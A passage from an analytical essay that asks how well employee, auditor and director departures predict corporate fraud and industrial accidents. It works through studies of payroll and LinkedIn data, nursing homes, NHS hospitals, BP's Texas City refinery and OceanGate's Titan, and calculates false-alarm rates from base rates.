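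The score for Wells Fargo rose steadily from 2008 to 2013, then dropped as the bank cut its sales goals and dismissed managers. Campbell and Shang saw a similar rise at companies that had a clean record until 2011 and then committed violations in at least two of the next six years. Scores gradually fell at companies that stayed clean. These comparisons start from known outcomes, whereas an investor in 2012 would have had to identify future violators from the scores alone.

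### Staff who leave while a fraud is hidden

Payroll data supplement the opinions in employee reviews by showing whether employees leave. Choi and Gipper (2019), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees*, linked confidential US Census records to the SEC's enforcement releases. They matched about 200 companies that had committed fraud with 200 similar companies, and followed 414,000 workers who were at the fraudulent companies before the fraud began.

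During and after the fraud, workers at the fraudulent companies earned about 9 per cent less than workers at the matched honest companies and were about 12 per cent more likely to leave. In the first year of the fraud, about 12.5 per cent of established staff left the fraudulent companies, compared with 9 per cent at the honest ones. That is about 1.4 times the normal rate, close to the 1.6 times that Gao and colleagues found for outside directors during known frauds.

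An outsider would have seen the fraudulent companies growing. Their headcount rose by 19 per cent in the first year of the fraud, 9 percentage points more than at the matched companies, and fell once the fraud had ended. Choi and Gipper suspect that executives replaced experienced staff with cheaper new ones to give an impression of growth without a large wage bill. New arrivals hid the loss of those who left, as with Hirschman's dissatisfied customers, but these companies may have hired them for that purpose.

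If Choi and Gipper are right, many of the people who left early did so for reasons other than noticing the fraud. Pay records give this some support. People who left in the first year of the fraud earned less for a while before their pay recovered, which suggests that many had not moved to a better job. But some may have left in a hurry because they disliked what they saw, and payroll data cannot be used to separate them from the rest.

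A revised version of the paper puts workers' total losses at about 50 per cent of annual wages. This is consistent with pay about 9 per cent lower, which adds up to roughly half of one year's pay over several years. Walsh describes the loss as half of everything the workers would have earned over ten years, which is hard to reconcile with a pay gap of that size.

*The Economic Consequences of Financial Misreporting*, a study of 374 restatements announced between 2007 and 2015, gives more support to the idea that staff sense trouble. It estimates turnover from the stock options that employees forfeit when they leave, and compares each company with its own record over the three years before the misreporting. Turnover rose by 13 per cent while the misreporting was hidden from outsiders, and by 30 per cent after the company announced the restatement. There was some evidence that the rise before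 the announcement was larger at companies with longer-serving staff, as one would expect if knowing a company well helps people notice that something is wrong.

The early rise is too small to be of much use as a warning. If 10 employees in 100 normally leave each year, a 13 per cent increase means about 11 leave. Staff turnover at an honest company varies by more than that from year to year with the job market. Employees also left no faster in more serious cases than in less serious ones until the restatement made the problem public, whereas Gao and colleagues found that more directors left during more serious frauds. Directors probably have a better idea of how bad the problem is.

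As with finance chiefs, much of the turnover comes after the announcement. Shen (2018), in *Labor Market Outcomes of Restatements for Corporate Accountants*, used LinkedIn to compare accountants with human resources staff at the same companies. After a restatement, the accountants were more likely to leave and less likely to be promoted. Comparing staff at the same company controls for anything that affected the whole company, such as a falling share price, so the accountants' careers seem to have suffered because of the accounting problems themselves.

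### Churn among accountants

Since few people in a company work on its accounts, turnover in the finance department ought to be more informative than overall turnover. Michael Dambra, Joshua Khavis and Zhiru Lin tested this most recently in *Accounting-employee flows and financial reporting quality* (2026). They used LinkedIn profiles compiled by the data firm Revelio Labs to track accounting staff at more than 1,600 companies from 2008 to 2021. They measured churn, in which new staff replace those who leave, separately from changes in the size of the department.

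Staff churn had the strongest links with reporting problems. Companies with more of it were more likely to misstate their annual accounts, file them late and disclose weak financial controls, and they paid higher audit fees. Richter reports that the connection was strongest where the accounting was complex or qualified accountants were hard to find. A department that replaces four of its ten accountants loses much of its knowledge of how the company's contracts and systems work.

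These results are mostly evidence that losing people causes mistakes, in line with the late filings and restatements that follow a finance chief's sudden death. They do not show that accountant turnover predicts fraud. Accountants would not obviously refuse to take part in fraud more often where they are scarce, though those who can easily find another job should, if anything, be quicker to refuse.

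The order of events is also unclear. Dambra, Khavis and Lin conclude that instability in the accounting department comes before reporting problems are revealed, but the problems may have begun before the instability and caused accountants to leave. Outsiders get a warning either way, but if the problems came first, better pay and more training for new staff would not have prevented the misstatement.

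Research on audit firms provides a cleaner test of whether losing experienced staff does harm. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Personnel Turnover, Auditor Labor Market, and Audit Quality*, used the LinkedIn profiles of 200,708 auditors at the four largest firms in the United States. Clients were more likely to misstate their accounts if their audit office had higher staff turnover, especially if the people who left were experienced or left during the busy season. These people worked for the auditor, and an office has many clients, so most of them probably did not leave because of one client's false accounts. The simplest explanation is that tired or inexperienced replacements missed errors that their predecessors would have caught.

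The LinkedIn data may be more useful for spotting misconduct as a list of names than as a statistic. An investor or journalist can use the profiles to see which accountants left in the past year and where they now work, and a few of them may be willing to explain why they left.

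## Staff turnover before accidents in hazardous industries

When an audit firm loses experienced staff, its clients' accounts contain more mistakes. In a hospital, mine or oil refinery, the same loss of experience can injure or kill people, even if those who left suspected nothing. A nurse who moves to be near her parents takes as much knowledge with her as one who quits in disgust. Accidents are not always misconduct, because a plant can explode even when everyone follows the rules. Some of the evidence concerns breaches of safety rules, but much of it concerns injuries and deaths whether or not anyone broke a rule.

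### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety specialists use lagging indicators, such as deaths and injuries, to count harm that has already happened. They use leading indicators, such as overdue equipment inspections, to measure conditions that make harm more likely. Staff turnover would be a leading indicator if it reliably rose before accidents.

Lagging indicators work well for common accidents. A large company has enough falls and car crashes each year to tell whether it is getting safer. But explosions are so rare that a plant can go for decades without one while its equipment decays. Engineers therefore treat the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks as a separate subject, called process safety.

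The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel, reviewed BP's five American refineries after an explosion at the one in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people in March 2005. BP's injury rates had been better than the industry average and improving, and its executives mistook this for evidence that the refineries were controlling the risk of a major accident. Most of the deaths they were used to seeing were unrelated to refining. In 2003, driving accidents caused 70 per cent of work-related deaths among BP's employees and contractors.

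BP also tied pay to these figures. The 2005 performance contract for the Texas City plant manager set targets for injuries, serious vehicle accidents, oil spills and greenhouse gases. Of these, only oil spills were arguably related to process safety. Refinery workers' bonuses depended partly on injury rates, which gave them a reason not to report injuries.

### Why losing staff might cause accidents

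Some knowledge is useful only in one workplace. *Evidence Base for the Future of Nursing Homes* makes this point about nursing assistants, who take their knowledge of a particular home and its residents with them when they leave. An equally well-trained replacement may not know which resident tries to get out of bed alone at night. Similarly, an experienced refinery worker might know which gauge tends to stick.

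Departures also leave the remaining staff with more work. Each shift has fewer people until replacements arrive, and then a smaller group of experienced workers has to supervise the newcomers.

The Baker panel warned that when years pass without a major accident, people stop understanding what the safety systems are for, start tolerating departures from procedure, and "can forget to be afraid". The panel was describing the effect of time, even on people who stay. Turnover presumably speeds this up, because it replaces people who remember the last accident with people who have only heard of it.

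But turnover can make a workplace safer. Healthcare Economist's *Is nursing home staff turnover a good quality metric* (2021) gives the example of a nursing home that dismisses a bad employee, which raises its turnover and improves its care. High turnover may also be a symptom of low pay or bad management, which would cause accidents even if nobody left. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare the same workplace when turnover is high and when it is low.

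### Nursing homes

American nursing homes have the best data for this purpose because the federal government has collected their payroll records since July 2016. In *High Nursing Staff Turnover In Nursing Homes Offers Important Quality Information* (2021), Gandhi, Yu and Grabowski used records of 492 million nursing shifts to calculate the share of nursing hours that turned over each year at 15,645 homes. A figure of 100 per cent means that a home replaced the equivalent of its whole nursing staff within a year. The median was about 94 per cent, but turnover far above 100 per cent at some homes raised the mean to about 128 per cent.

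Turnover was related to a home's official star rating for quality, its location, whether it belonged to a chain or was run for profit, and how many of its residents relied on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. For example, *Profit Status and Employee Turnover in Iowa Nursing Homes* (Sharma and Xu, 2021) found that annual turnover among nursing staff was 61.1 per cent at for-profit homes and 49.6 per cent at others. A home that saves money on wages may also save on equipment and training, so a simple comparison between homes cannot show that turnover itself harms residents.

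In *Health Care Staff Turnover and Quality of Care at Nursing Homes*, Shen, McGarry and Gandhi (2023) compared each of 13,826 nursing homes with itself over time, from April 2017 to December 2019. They measured the share of hours worked by staff hired within the previous 90 days, which averaged 15 per cent. They also held total staffing and administrator turnover constant, so the result reflects the replacement of nursing staff rather than a shortage of them.

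When the share of new nursing staff in nursing homes was 10 percentage points higher in the two weeks before a health inspection, inspectors issued 0.241 more citations, an increase of about 4 per cent on the average of 5.98 (95 per cent range roughly 1 to 7 per cent). A citation records that the home failed to meet a federal standard, so it is closer to misconduct than an accident is. Measures of residents' health also got worse, but by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

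This is good evidence that staff turnover does some harm, because a home's ownership, location and usual standard of management cannot explain why it did worse in one month than in another. A temporary crisis could still explain part of the effect, if a home that ran out of money both lost staff and stopped buying supplies. The effect is also too small to be much use as a warning. If a home had a 10 per cent chance of a serious breach, even a large rise in the share of new staff, from 15 to 25 per cent, would increase that chance proportionally by 4 per cent, to 10.4 per cent.

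Later work covering 2020 to 2024 found similarly modest links. Petterson, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, estimated that when annual turnover was one standard deviation higher, long-stay residents had about 8 per cent higher odds of becoming less able to move independently. The odds were 7 per cent higher for pressure ulcers and under 3 per cent higher for returning to hospital. Turnover had almost no link with antipsychotic use among long-stay residents. These estimates rely more on comparisons between homes, and Petterson and colleagues accept that differences in leadership or the local job market may explain some of them.

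Being short of staff on particular days also seems to harm care. Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Staffing Instability With Quality of Nursing Home Care*, counted the days on which each of 14,717 homes had far fewer staff than usual. Homes where this happened more often among licensed practical nurses and nursing assistants provided worse care, even when their average staffing was the same. Kwon and Bowblis (2026), in *Associations between nursing home leadership turnover and resident satisfaction*, describe the effect on residents of losing a home's administrator or director of nursing as underexplored.

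### Hospitals and mines

In *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts*, the largest study of turnover and deaths, Moscelli, Mello and colleagues (2024) linked monthly payroll records from 148 English hospital trusts to patient deaths between 2010 and 2019. They tested whether more patients died within 30 days of admission in the month after more nurses or senior doctors had left, compared with other months at the same trust in the same year.

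In an average month, 2.35 per cent of a trust's nurses left. When that rate was one standard deviation higher, with about 20 more nurses leaving, the risk of death rose by 0.035 percentage points from a base of 2.69 per cent, or 35 more deaths per 100,000 admissions. An increase of one standard deviation among senior doctors, about seven more leaving, was associated with 14 more deaths per 100,000 admissions. The risk of death was about 0.6 percentage points lower in July to September than in January to March, a difference 17 times as large as the one for nurses.

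The paper overstates these results when it turns them into percentages. It puts the increase for nurses at 8.89 per cent of the normal death rate because it treats 239 extra deaths a month across the whole country as 239 per 100,000 admissions. The correct increase is 35 per 100,000 admissions on a normal rate of 2,690, or 1.3 per cent. For doctors, the correct figure is 0.5 per cent instead of 3.56.

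Moscelli and colleagues found no significant link for patients whose admission was planned, perhaps because emergency patients depend more on a team whose members know each other. But only 0.47 per cent of planned patients die, so a small effect would be hard to detect. A 1.3 per cent increase in deaths would add 0.006 percentage points to that rate, which is well within the study's margin of error (−0.009 to 0.016). The link with overall deaths nearly doubled when the researchers averaged turnover over nine months, but at twelve months it shrank and was no longer significant. That pattern is hard to explain if the cause is a lasting loss of knowledge.

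An exhausting month on understaffed wards could both drive nurses to resign and lead to more patient deaths. The resignations would then be partly a symptom of those conditions. It is unlikely that these results arise because nurses foresee the deaths and resign.

The evidence on turnover is less direct in mining. *The impact of employment restriction on the risk of an accident* (2024) covers Polish mines from 2006 to 2020, when employment fell by about 30 per cent and the relative risk of an accident rose from 1.28 to 2.33. Most of the workers who left were not replaced, so the study measures a shrinking workforce, not the replacement of one worker by another. Coal production fell by more than 40 per cent, so the mines had more workers per tonne by the end. Thin staffing is therefore a less obvious explanation than the loss of experienced miners or worse conditions in the remaining seams.

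Safety+Health's *Long shifts, inexperience boost miners' injury risk* describes a University of Illinois at Chicago analysis of nearly 546,000 American injury reports filed between 1983 and 2015. Being new to the job was one risk factor, and working a shift of nine hours or more was another. Accidents during these long shifts were 32 per cent more likely to be fatal and 73 per cent more likely to injure several miners. A short-staffed mine may well have both risks, with new recruits working alongside experienced miners on overtime. But the records include only miners who were hurt, so nobody can calculate how much riskier a newcomer is without also knowing how many new miners worked safely.

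### Nine plant managers at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped from a stack, formed a vapour cloud and caught fire. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. BP's policy required a qualified supervisor or technical expert to be present for the restart, but neither was.

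Nine plant managers had run the refinery since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. A few weeks before the explosion, consultants from the Telos Group told its leaders that they had "never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes" in so short a time, and that the turnover made safety very difficult to manage.

These managers did not leave because they foresaw a disaster. BP had acquired the refinery in its 1998 merger with Amoco and kept changing its mind about how to run it together with the chemical plants nearby. For a while the official plant manager was a BP vice-president based in London, while the operations manager ran the refinery in practice. A count of plant managers therefore misses some changes that mattered to the workforce, such as the operations manager's departure in 2002, and includes at least one that probably mattered little.

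The Baker panel concluded that frequent changes of manager had weakened the safety culture at Texas City and at two other BP refineries, Toledo in Ohio and Whiting in Indiana. It reasoned that a plant with strong safety systems and a strong culture might cope with a new manager, but that one lacking either depends on the individual in charge. Workers at Toledo told the panel that each manager had brought different priorities, and that they had come to see the refinery as a training ground for executives on their way to other jobs.

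The panel also surveyed the workforce at all five refineries, which allows a rough check on its conclusion:

| Refinery | Plant managers since 1997 | Operators who disagreed that management's actions put a high priority on process safety | Operators who thought production pressure led to cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 2 | 12% | 11% |
| Carson | 4 | 17% | 19% |
| Whiting | 5 | 16% | 28% |
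| Toledo | 5 | 54% | 49% |
| Texas City | 9 | 29% | 35% |

Cherry Point had the fewest managers and the most confident operators, which fits the panel's argument. But operators at Toledo were much more critical than those at Texas City, which had nearly twice as many managers, and Whiting had as many managers as Toledo but far happier operators. The panel also noted that the good safety cultures at Cherry Point and Carson largely dated from before BP bought them in 2000. BP may have had less reason to replace the manager of a well-run refinery. The survey also took place after the explosion, which could have changed the answers at Texas City in either direction.

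The explosion happened at the refinery with the most managers, but with five refineries, that would happen by chance one time in five. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board published its own findings, it pointed out that the Baker panel had not tried to determine the cause of the accident. The Board did investigate the cause and found that poorly managed mergers, reorganisations, leadership changes and budget cuts had together greatly increased the risk. After the merger, for instance, BP broke up Amoco's central process safety group and left most of its work to the individual refineries.

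People inside BP had better warnings about the Texas City refinery than the turnover among its managers. A study in 2002 had linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of cuts in maintenance. The refinery had three major accidents in 2004, some of them fatal, yet BP's executives told it to cut its capital spending for 2005 by another 25 per cent. Its key risks for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone". Turnover may help to explain why nobody acted on these warnings for long enough to fix the problems, since each new manager inherited the problems from a predecessor.

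In September 2022 a fire killed two workers at the Toledo refinery, more than 15 years after the panel had criticised it for losing managers. Chemistry World reports that BP had investigated a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 without introducing measures to stop it happening again. The investigators of the fire blame failures such as a flood of more than 3,700 alarms in 12 hours, and nothing in their account connects the deaths with turnover.

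### David Lochridge and the Titan

OceanGate was a small American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called Titan. In June 2023 Titan imploded on the way down and killed all five people aboard. More than five years earlier, OceanGate had dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, a submersible pilot and engineer. The Washington Examiner's *Coast Guard Titan submersible investigation finds ‘glaring disparities’ in safety protocols* calls him the company's most experienced expert.

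In February 2018 Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, alleging that OceanGate had fired him for raising concerns about how it was developing and testing Titan's first hull. According to CBS News, the company responded by suing him for breaking a confidentiality agreement, much as Theranos threatened its former employees.

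The US Coast Guard published the results of its two-year investigation in August 2025 (U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025)). It mainly blamed the way OceanGate had designed, certified, maintained and inspected Titan. The Jerusalem Post reported, for example, that Titan repeatedly dived to about 3,800 metres with a window rated for 650. The Coast Guard also found that Lochridge's dismissal was part of a pattern in which OceanGate "used firings of senior staff members and the looming threat of being fired" to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns.

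OceanGate's dismissals could have increased the danger by removing people who knew enough to object and by showing the remaining staff what happened to those who did. Skilling's resignation from Enron made it easier for Sherron Watkins to speak up because she was afraid of him, whereas the person OceanGate's staff had to fear, chief executive Stockton Rush, stayed until he died aboard Titan.

Lochridge's exit differs from the turnover in nursing homes because the reason for it mattered more than the loss of one employee. OceanGate's turnover figures would have shown a small company losing a senior manager, which is ordinary. But Lochridge, the head of marine operations, told the government in his complaint that he thought the company was not testing its hull properly. Some dismissed employees make unfounded accusations, but his concerned engineering that an inspector could examine.

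The Coast Guard found that OSHA did not follow up the complaint properly and recommended better communication between the two agencies (The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*). Jason Neubauer, who chaired the investigation, called the deaths preventable and said that operators trying new ideas outside the existing rules needed stronger oversight (HSToday's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation Releases Report on Titan Submersible Disaster*).

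The implosion came more than five years after Lochridge's dismissal, so a study that stopped counting after twelve months would have classed the dismissal as a false alarm, as with Ernst & Young's resignation from Super Micro. The hull that imploded was also a replacement for the one he had complained about. He was right about how OceanGate treated engineering risks but did not predict the particular failure.

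### Who tracks turnover, and why so few do

Nursing homes are unusual in having a regulator that publishes their staff turnover. In July 2022, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services added annual turnover among registered nurses, all nursing staff and administrators to its star ratings. It could do this because it already had every home's payroll records.

The official measure of turnover in nursing homes leaves out anyone who works fewer than 120 hours in their first 90 days. The rule is meant to exclude people who only cover an occasional shift, but it also excludes regular employees who quit within weeks. Petterson and colleagues found that it excluded 45 per cent of new nursing staff by 2022 and 2023. They sorted homes into ten equal groups by turnover, once with the short-term staff and once without, and only 30 per cent of homes were in the same group both times. Homes that relied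 heavily on contract workers tended to look more stable under the official measure than they were.

The two turnover measures predicted residents' health almost equally well, with nearly the same links to all ten outcomes. But the choice between them greatly affects a home's published rating, which matters to the families who use it. Petterson and colleagues suggest publishing both figures, or giving more weight to leavers who had worked more hours.

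OSHA's process safety rule, in force since 1992, requires American refineries and chemical plants to review the risks before they change chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities, but not before they change staff or organisation. Guidelines from two industry bodies, the Center for Chemical Process Safety and the American Chemistry Council, recommend reviewing those changes too, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive has recommended it. The Chemical Safety Board cited a 2002 survey in which only 44 per cent of chemical processing companies did so. BP's policy required such reviews at its Texas City refinery, but the refinery generally skipped them when it changed its leaders or structure.

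There are good reasons not to set a target for turnover. Healthcare Economist argues that rating nursing homes on turnover penalizes those that dismiss bad staff, and adds nothing if the ratings already capture the quality of care. Similarly, a refinery manager whose bonus depended on low turnover would have a reason to keep a careless operator. Bonuses for low injury rates gave BP's workers a reason not to report injuries. A turnover rate is also meaningless for the most important jobs, such as plant manager, because a refinery has only one.

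A company avoids these problems if it reviews each important departure beforehand. The review covers what the person knows, who will take over and whether several changes are happening at once, and the company can still dismiss someone who is bad at the job. BP adopted this approach for plant managers after the explosion, and said that the next managers of Texas City and Toledo would stay for at least five years.

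## How often an exit is a false alarm

Studies seldom report what share of exits come before misconduct, but some give the figures needed to calculate it.

### From a change of auditor to a probability

The earlier estimate that a change of auditor raises the chance of a Big R restatement from 3 to about 8 per cent rests on three rates in PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025):

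restatement rate × share of restating companies that had changed auditor ÷ share of all companies that change auditor = 0.03 × 0.29 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 8 per cent

In a group of 10,000 companies, 300 would restate their accounts, and 87 of those would have changed auditor first. But 1,100 companies in total would have changed auditor, so 1,013 of the changes, or 92 per cent, would be false alarms. Anyone watching only for auditor changes would also miss the other 213 restatements. Of the 8,900 companies that kept their auditor, 2.4 per cent would restate, so the risk is more than three times as high after a change.

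This calculation treats twenty-year averages as figures for a typical year and assumes that all three describe the same companies. The 3 per cent is also rounded. If the true rate were 2.5 or 3.5 per cent, the answer would be 6.6 or 9.2 per cent. A restatement announced thirteen months after a change is not counted. If half of all Big R restatements corrected honest errors, and auditors changed equally often before both kinds, the chance that a change would be followed by a restatement correcting dishonest reporting would be about 4 per cent.

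### Narrow and broad definitions of trouble

The figures from Fahlenbrach and colleagues allow the same calculation for outside directors who leave unexpectedly. The table adds the extra risk they found to the average for all companies. This slightly overstates the result because the average already includes companies with surprise departures.

| Exit | Event in the next year | All companies | After the exit | Likelihood ratio | False alarms |
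|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of auditor | Big R restatement | 3% | 7.9% | 2.8 | 92% |
| Surprise director departure | Restatement for irregularities | 1.57% | 2.0% | 1.3 | 98% |
| Surprise director departure | Class action alleging fraud | 3.78% | 4.7% | 1.3 | 95% |
| Surprise director departure | Extreme fall in the share price | 13.8% | 15.1% | 1.1 | 85% |
| Surprise director departure | Any of these three, or a badly received acquisition | 18.8% | 21.9% | 1.2 | 78% |

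The likelihood ratio for directors' exits is no higher in the last row than in the second, even though the share of false alarms falls from 98 to 78 per cent. Nearly one company in five has some bad event in any year, so someone picking companies at random would also be right about a fifth of the time. A researcher can make almost any exit look like a good predictor by counting more things as trouble.

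The starting rate also changes with the economy. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, report that about 4.8 per cent of large American companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light in 2000 and 2001, at the end of the technology boom, compared with 2.3 per cent in 2004 and 2005. If a change of auditor had a likelihood ratio of 2.8 for this kind of fraud too, it would have implied a 12 per cent chance of fraud in the first period and a 6 per cent chance in the second.

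### Misconduct that nobody finds

All these figures include only the trouble that came to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much stays hidden. About a fifth of large American companies used Andersen in 2001. They all had to find a new auditor, while journalists, short sellers and their own directors were unusually suspicious of them.

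The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. If so:

share of fraud normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

They looked at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies with assets above $750 million, counting misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their results imply that 51 of the former Andersen clients (14.4 per cent) and 117 of the others (4.9 per cent) restated their accounts for more than a clerical error. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.34. Auditors exposed fraud at only about 7 of the former Andersen clients and 14 of the others, which gives 0.29. Pooling the two estimates, they conclude that about a third of fraud normally comes to light, with a 95 per cent range from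 24 to 45 per cent.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies holds up fairly well. They did not score significantly worse on any of eight measures of misreporting in the years before Enron, and the gap in exposed misconduct between them and other companies had largely closed by 2004 to 2006. The assumption that scrutiny exposed everything is certainly false, but correcting it would raise the estimate of hidden fraud. I worry more that new auditors who had just watched Andersen collapse may have insisted on correcting judgement calls they would normally have let pass. Those restatements would make ordinary detection look worse than it is.

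On these estimates, about 10 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud in an average year between 1998 and 2005, but only 3.4 per cent were committing fraud that later came to light. The next table shows how the choice of starting rate changes the probability that an exit signals fraud. It again assumes that the ratio of 2.8 holds for every definition, which nobody has tested, so it is an illustration and not a forecast.

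| Definition | Companies later caught | Estimated true share | Chance after an auditor change, using those caught | Chance after an auditor change, using the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposes | 0.8% | 2.5% | 2% | 7% |
| Conduct that leads to an SEC enforcement release | 2.6% | 8% | 7% | 20% |
| Securities fraud alleged in a class action | 3.4% | 10% | 9% | 24% |
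| Misstatement beyond a clerical error | 13.5% | 41% | 30% | 66% |

The same exit can imply a 2 per cent or a 66 per cent chance of misconduct, depending on what counts as misconduct and whether hidden cases are included. Dyck and colleagues warn that the 41 per cent is not the share of companies with severe misreporting, since many of these misstatements were minor. Their estimates also come mostly from the years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took full effect.

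Hidden fraud changes the likelihood ratio much less than it changes the chance of fraud after an exit, provided that the exit does not affect the chance of getting caught. If only a third of Big R errors come to light, whether or not the auditor changes, the true chance of such an error after an auditor change is about 24 per cent instead of 8, but the likelihood ratio rises only from 2.8 to 3.1.

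However, a new auditor may well change the chance that false accounts are detected. Andersen's clients changed auditor for a reason unrelated to their own accounts, but they restated three times as often as other companies, about the same gap as the PCAOB staff found for ordinary changes. Suppose, as an extreme case, that new auditors find every old error and existing auditors find a third of them. The 2.4 per cent restatement rate among companies that kept their auditor would then imply that 7.2 per cent had errors, against 7.9 per cent of those that changed. A change of auditor would still predict which companies were about to announce a restatement, but it would be nearly useless for finding out which had false accounts.

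That is too pessimistic about ordinary changes. Few new auditors work under the suspicion that followed Enron, and their alertness does not explain why Burks and Stevens found more restatements after late dismissals than after early ones. But detection probably accounts for some of the 2.8. Quiet exits may produce the opposite error. If the one person likely to report a fraud leaves and says nothing, the fraud may never come to light, and researchers will record the exit as a false alarm.

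### What a wrong prediction costs

Whether a 92 per cent false alarm rate is tolerable depends on how much harm each false alarm does. *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) compared seven statistical models for predicting accounting fraud. Even the best models produced more than 100 false alarms for every fraud they caught. The Kelley School of Business gives an example with 10,000 companies, 60 of them fraudulent. The newer models catch 42 of the frauds (70 per cent) but also flag 3,976 honest companies (40 per cent). That is a likelihood ratio of 1.75, so a flag raises the chance of fraud from 0.6 to about 1 per cent.

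The share of frauds a model catches is, on its own, a poor guide to how often its warnings are right. COBS Insights' *Predicting fraud before it happens* (2026) describes a model that has identified around 88 per cent of future fraudulent companies since 2006, often up to four years ahead. If 2 per cent of companies commit fraud and a model with that detection rate also flags 10 per cent of honest companies, about 15 per cent of its warnings will be right. If it flags 40 per cent of honest companies, only about 4 per cent will be.

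Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, puts prices on the errors for audit firms. On average, an auditor gains $156 million by catching a fraud and loses $1.2 million on a false alarm. If p is the chance that a warning is right, acting on it pays when:

p × 156 > (1 − p) × 1.2

Auditors save more than they spend by acting on a model's flags only when p, the share of flags that are real frauds, is above about 0.8 per cent. Beneish counts 217 frauds caught against 54,400 false alarms, so p is only 0.4 per cent, and the models would cost auditors $65 billion to save $34 billion. The count includes each fraudulent company once but each honest company once for every year observed, which probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The average saving also depends on a few very large frauds. At the median, catching a fraud saves $6.5 million and a false alarm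 costs $0.3 million, which raises the threshold to 4.4 per cent.

An exit should change a decision only when it moves the estimated chance of misconduct across the decision threshold. A surprise director departure raises the chance of a restatement for irregularities from 1.57 to about 2 per cent. Both figures lie between the two thresholds of 0.8 and 4.4 per cent, so an auditor using either threshold would make the same decision with or without the news. A change of auditor raises the chance of a Big R restatement from 3 to 8 per cent, which crosses the higher threshold, although many of those restatements are less costly than the frauds Beneish had in mind.

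Other outsiders face different costs from false alarms. In a 2021 version of their paper, Beneish and Vorst found that two of the older models could benefit investors. Several models were worthwhile for regulators, who can limit the cost of false alarms by choosing how many investigations to open. A regulator with staff for twenty inquiries can investigate the twenty companies that look worst without deciding whether each exit probably means fraud.

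A surprise director departure adds little to an investor's expected loss from fraud. It raises the chance of a fraud lawsuit by 0.9 percentage points, and Dyck and colleagues use an estimate that an exposed fraud costs shareholders 25 per cent of the company's value. The added expected loss is therefore about 0.2 per cent of the holding, or $2,250 on $1 million. The share price typically falls by more than that when the departure becomes public, so selling afterwards for fear of fraud alone makes little sense. Spending an afternoon reading the accounts might be worthwhile. A public accusation needs far stronger evidence. If a false accusation does as much harm as a true one does good, the probability of fraud must exceed 50 per cent to justify making one.

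### Sudden exits that people have forgotten

KPMG's sudden resignation in April 2013 from Herbalife, which sells nutrition products through independent distributors, had most of the features of a bad exit. Herbalife had no replacement auditor ready, and the investor Bill Ackman was publicly calling the company a pyramid scheme. KPMG also withdrew its approval of three years of accounts, according to International Accounting Bulletin.

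KPMG resigned as Herbalife's auditor in 2013 after Scott London, the partner who had led the audit, was accused of insider trading in Herbalife's shares. KPMG told Herbalife that it was resigning only because it was no longer independent, not because of the accounts or management's integrity. Fox Business' *Herbalife Soars After Re-Audit Finds No Material Changes* reports that London pleaded guilty to securities fraud that July. PricewaterhouseCoopers re-audited 2010 through 2012, and Herbalife announced that the accounts had not materially changed.

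In 2016 Herbalife agreed to pay $200 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had deceived its distributors, and in 2020 it paid more than $120 million over bribery in China. KPMG's resignation was not evidence of either, because London's conduct would have forced KPMG to resign even if Herbalife had been honest.

Moderna, the vaccine maker, lost its finance chief even more abruptly. Jorge Gomez started on 9 May 2022, and two days later the company announced that he had left (Fortune, 2022). In between, his previous employer, the dental equipment maker Dentsply Sirona, had disclosed an internal investigation into matters including its financial reporting. An outsider who knew only that Gomez had left Moderna within days of starting would have suspected the wrong company. The more useful signal was his earlier exit from Dentsply, whose audit committee had begun its investigation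 in March, but that exit looked like a move to a better job.

People have forgotten these cases, and most other resignations like Skilling's, because no scandal followed. Databases of enforcement releases and lawsuits omit investigations that found nothing. Press coverage at the time of an exit is also unrepresentative. Fahlenbrach and colleagues decided against using newspaper reports to identify surprise departures because the press seldom covers directors' exits and favours the best-known people.

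Selective memory can make auditor changes seem much better predictors of trouble than they are. In the earlier example, 87 auditor changes came before a restatement and 1,013 did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that people remember half of the first group and 1% of the second. They will remember about 44 changes that came before a restatement and 10 that did not, and conclude that about 80% of auditor changes are followed by one, when the true figure is about 8%.

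### When several people leave

Two exits can be stronger evidence than one. An outsider can multiply their likelihood ratios if the exits are independent, meaning that one makes the other no more likely, both among companies with a problem and among companies without one. The next table does this for auditor changes and surprise director departures at 10,000 companies, 300 of which will announce a Big R restatement. It assumes that directors' exits are as informative about these restatements as about restatements for irregularities.

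| Rule for raising an alarm | Alarms | Restatements caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor changed | 1,100 | 87 | 7.9% |
| Auditor changed or a director left unexpectedly | 2,264 | 122 | 5.4% |
| Auditor changed and a director left unexpectedly | 146 | 14 | 9.8% |

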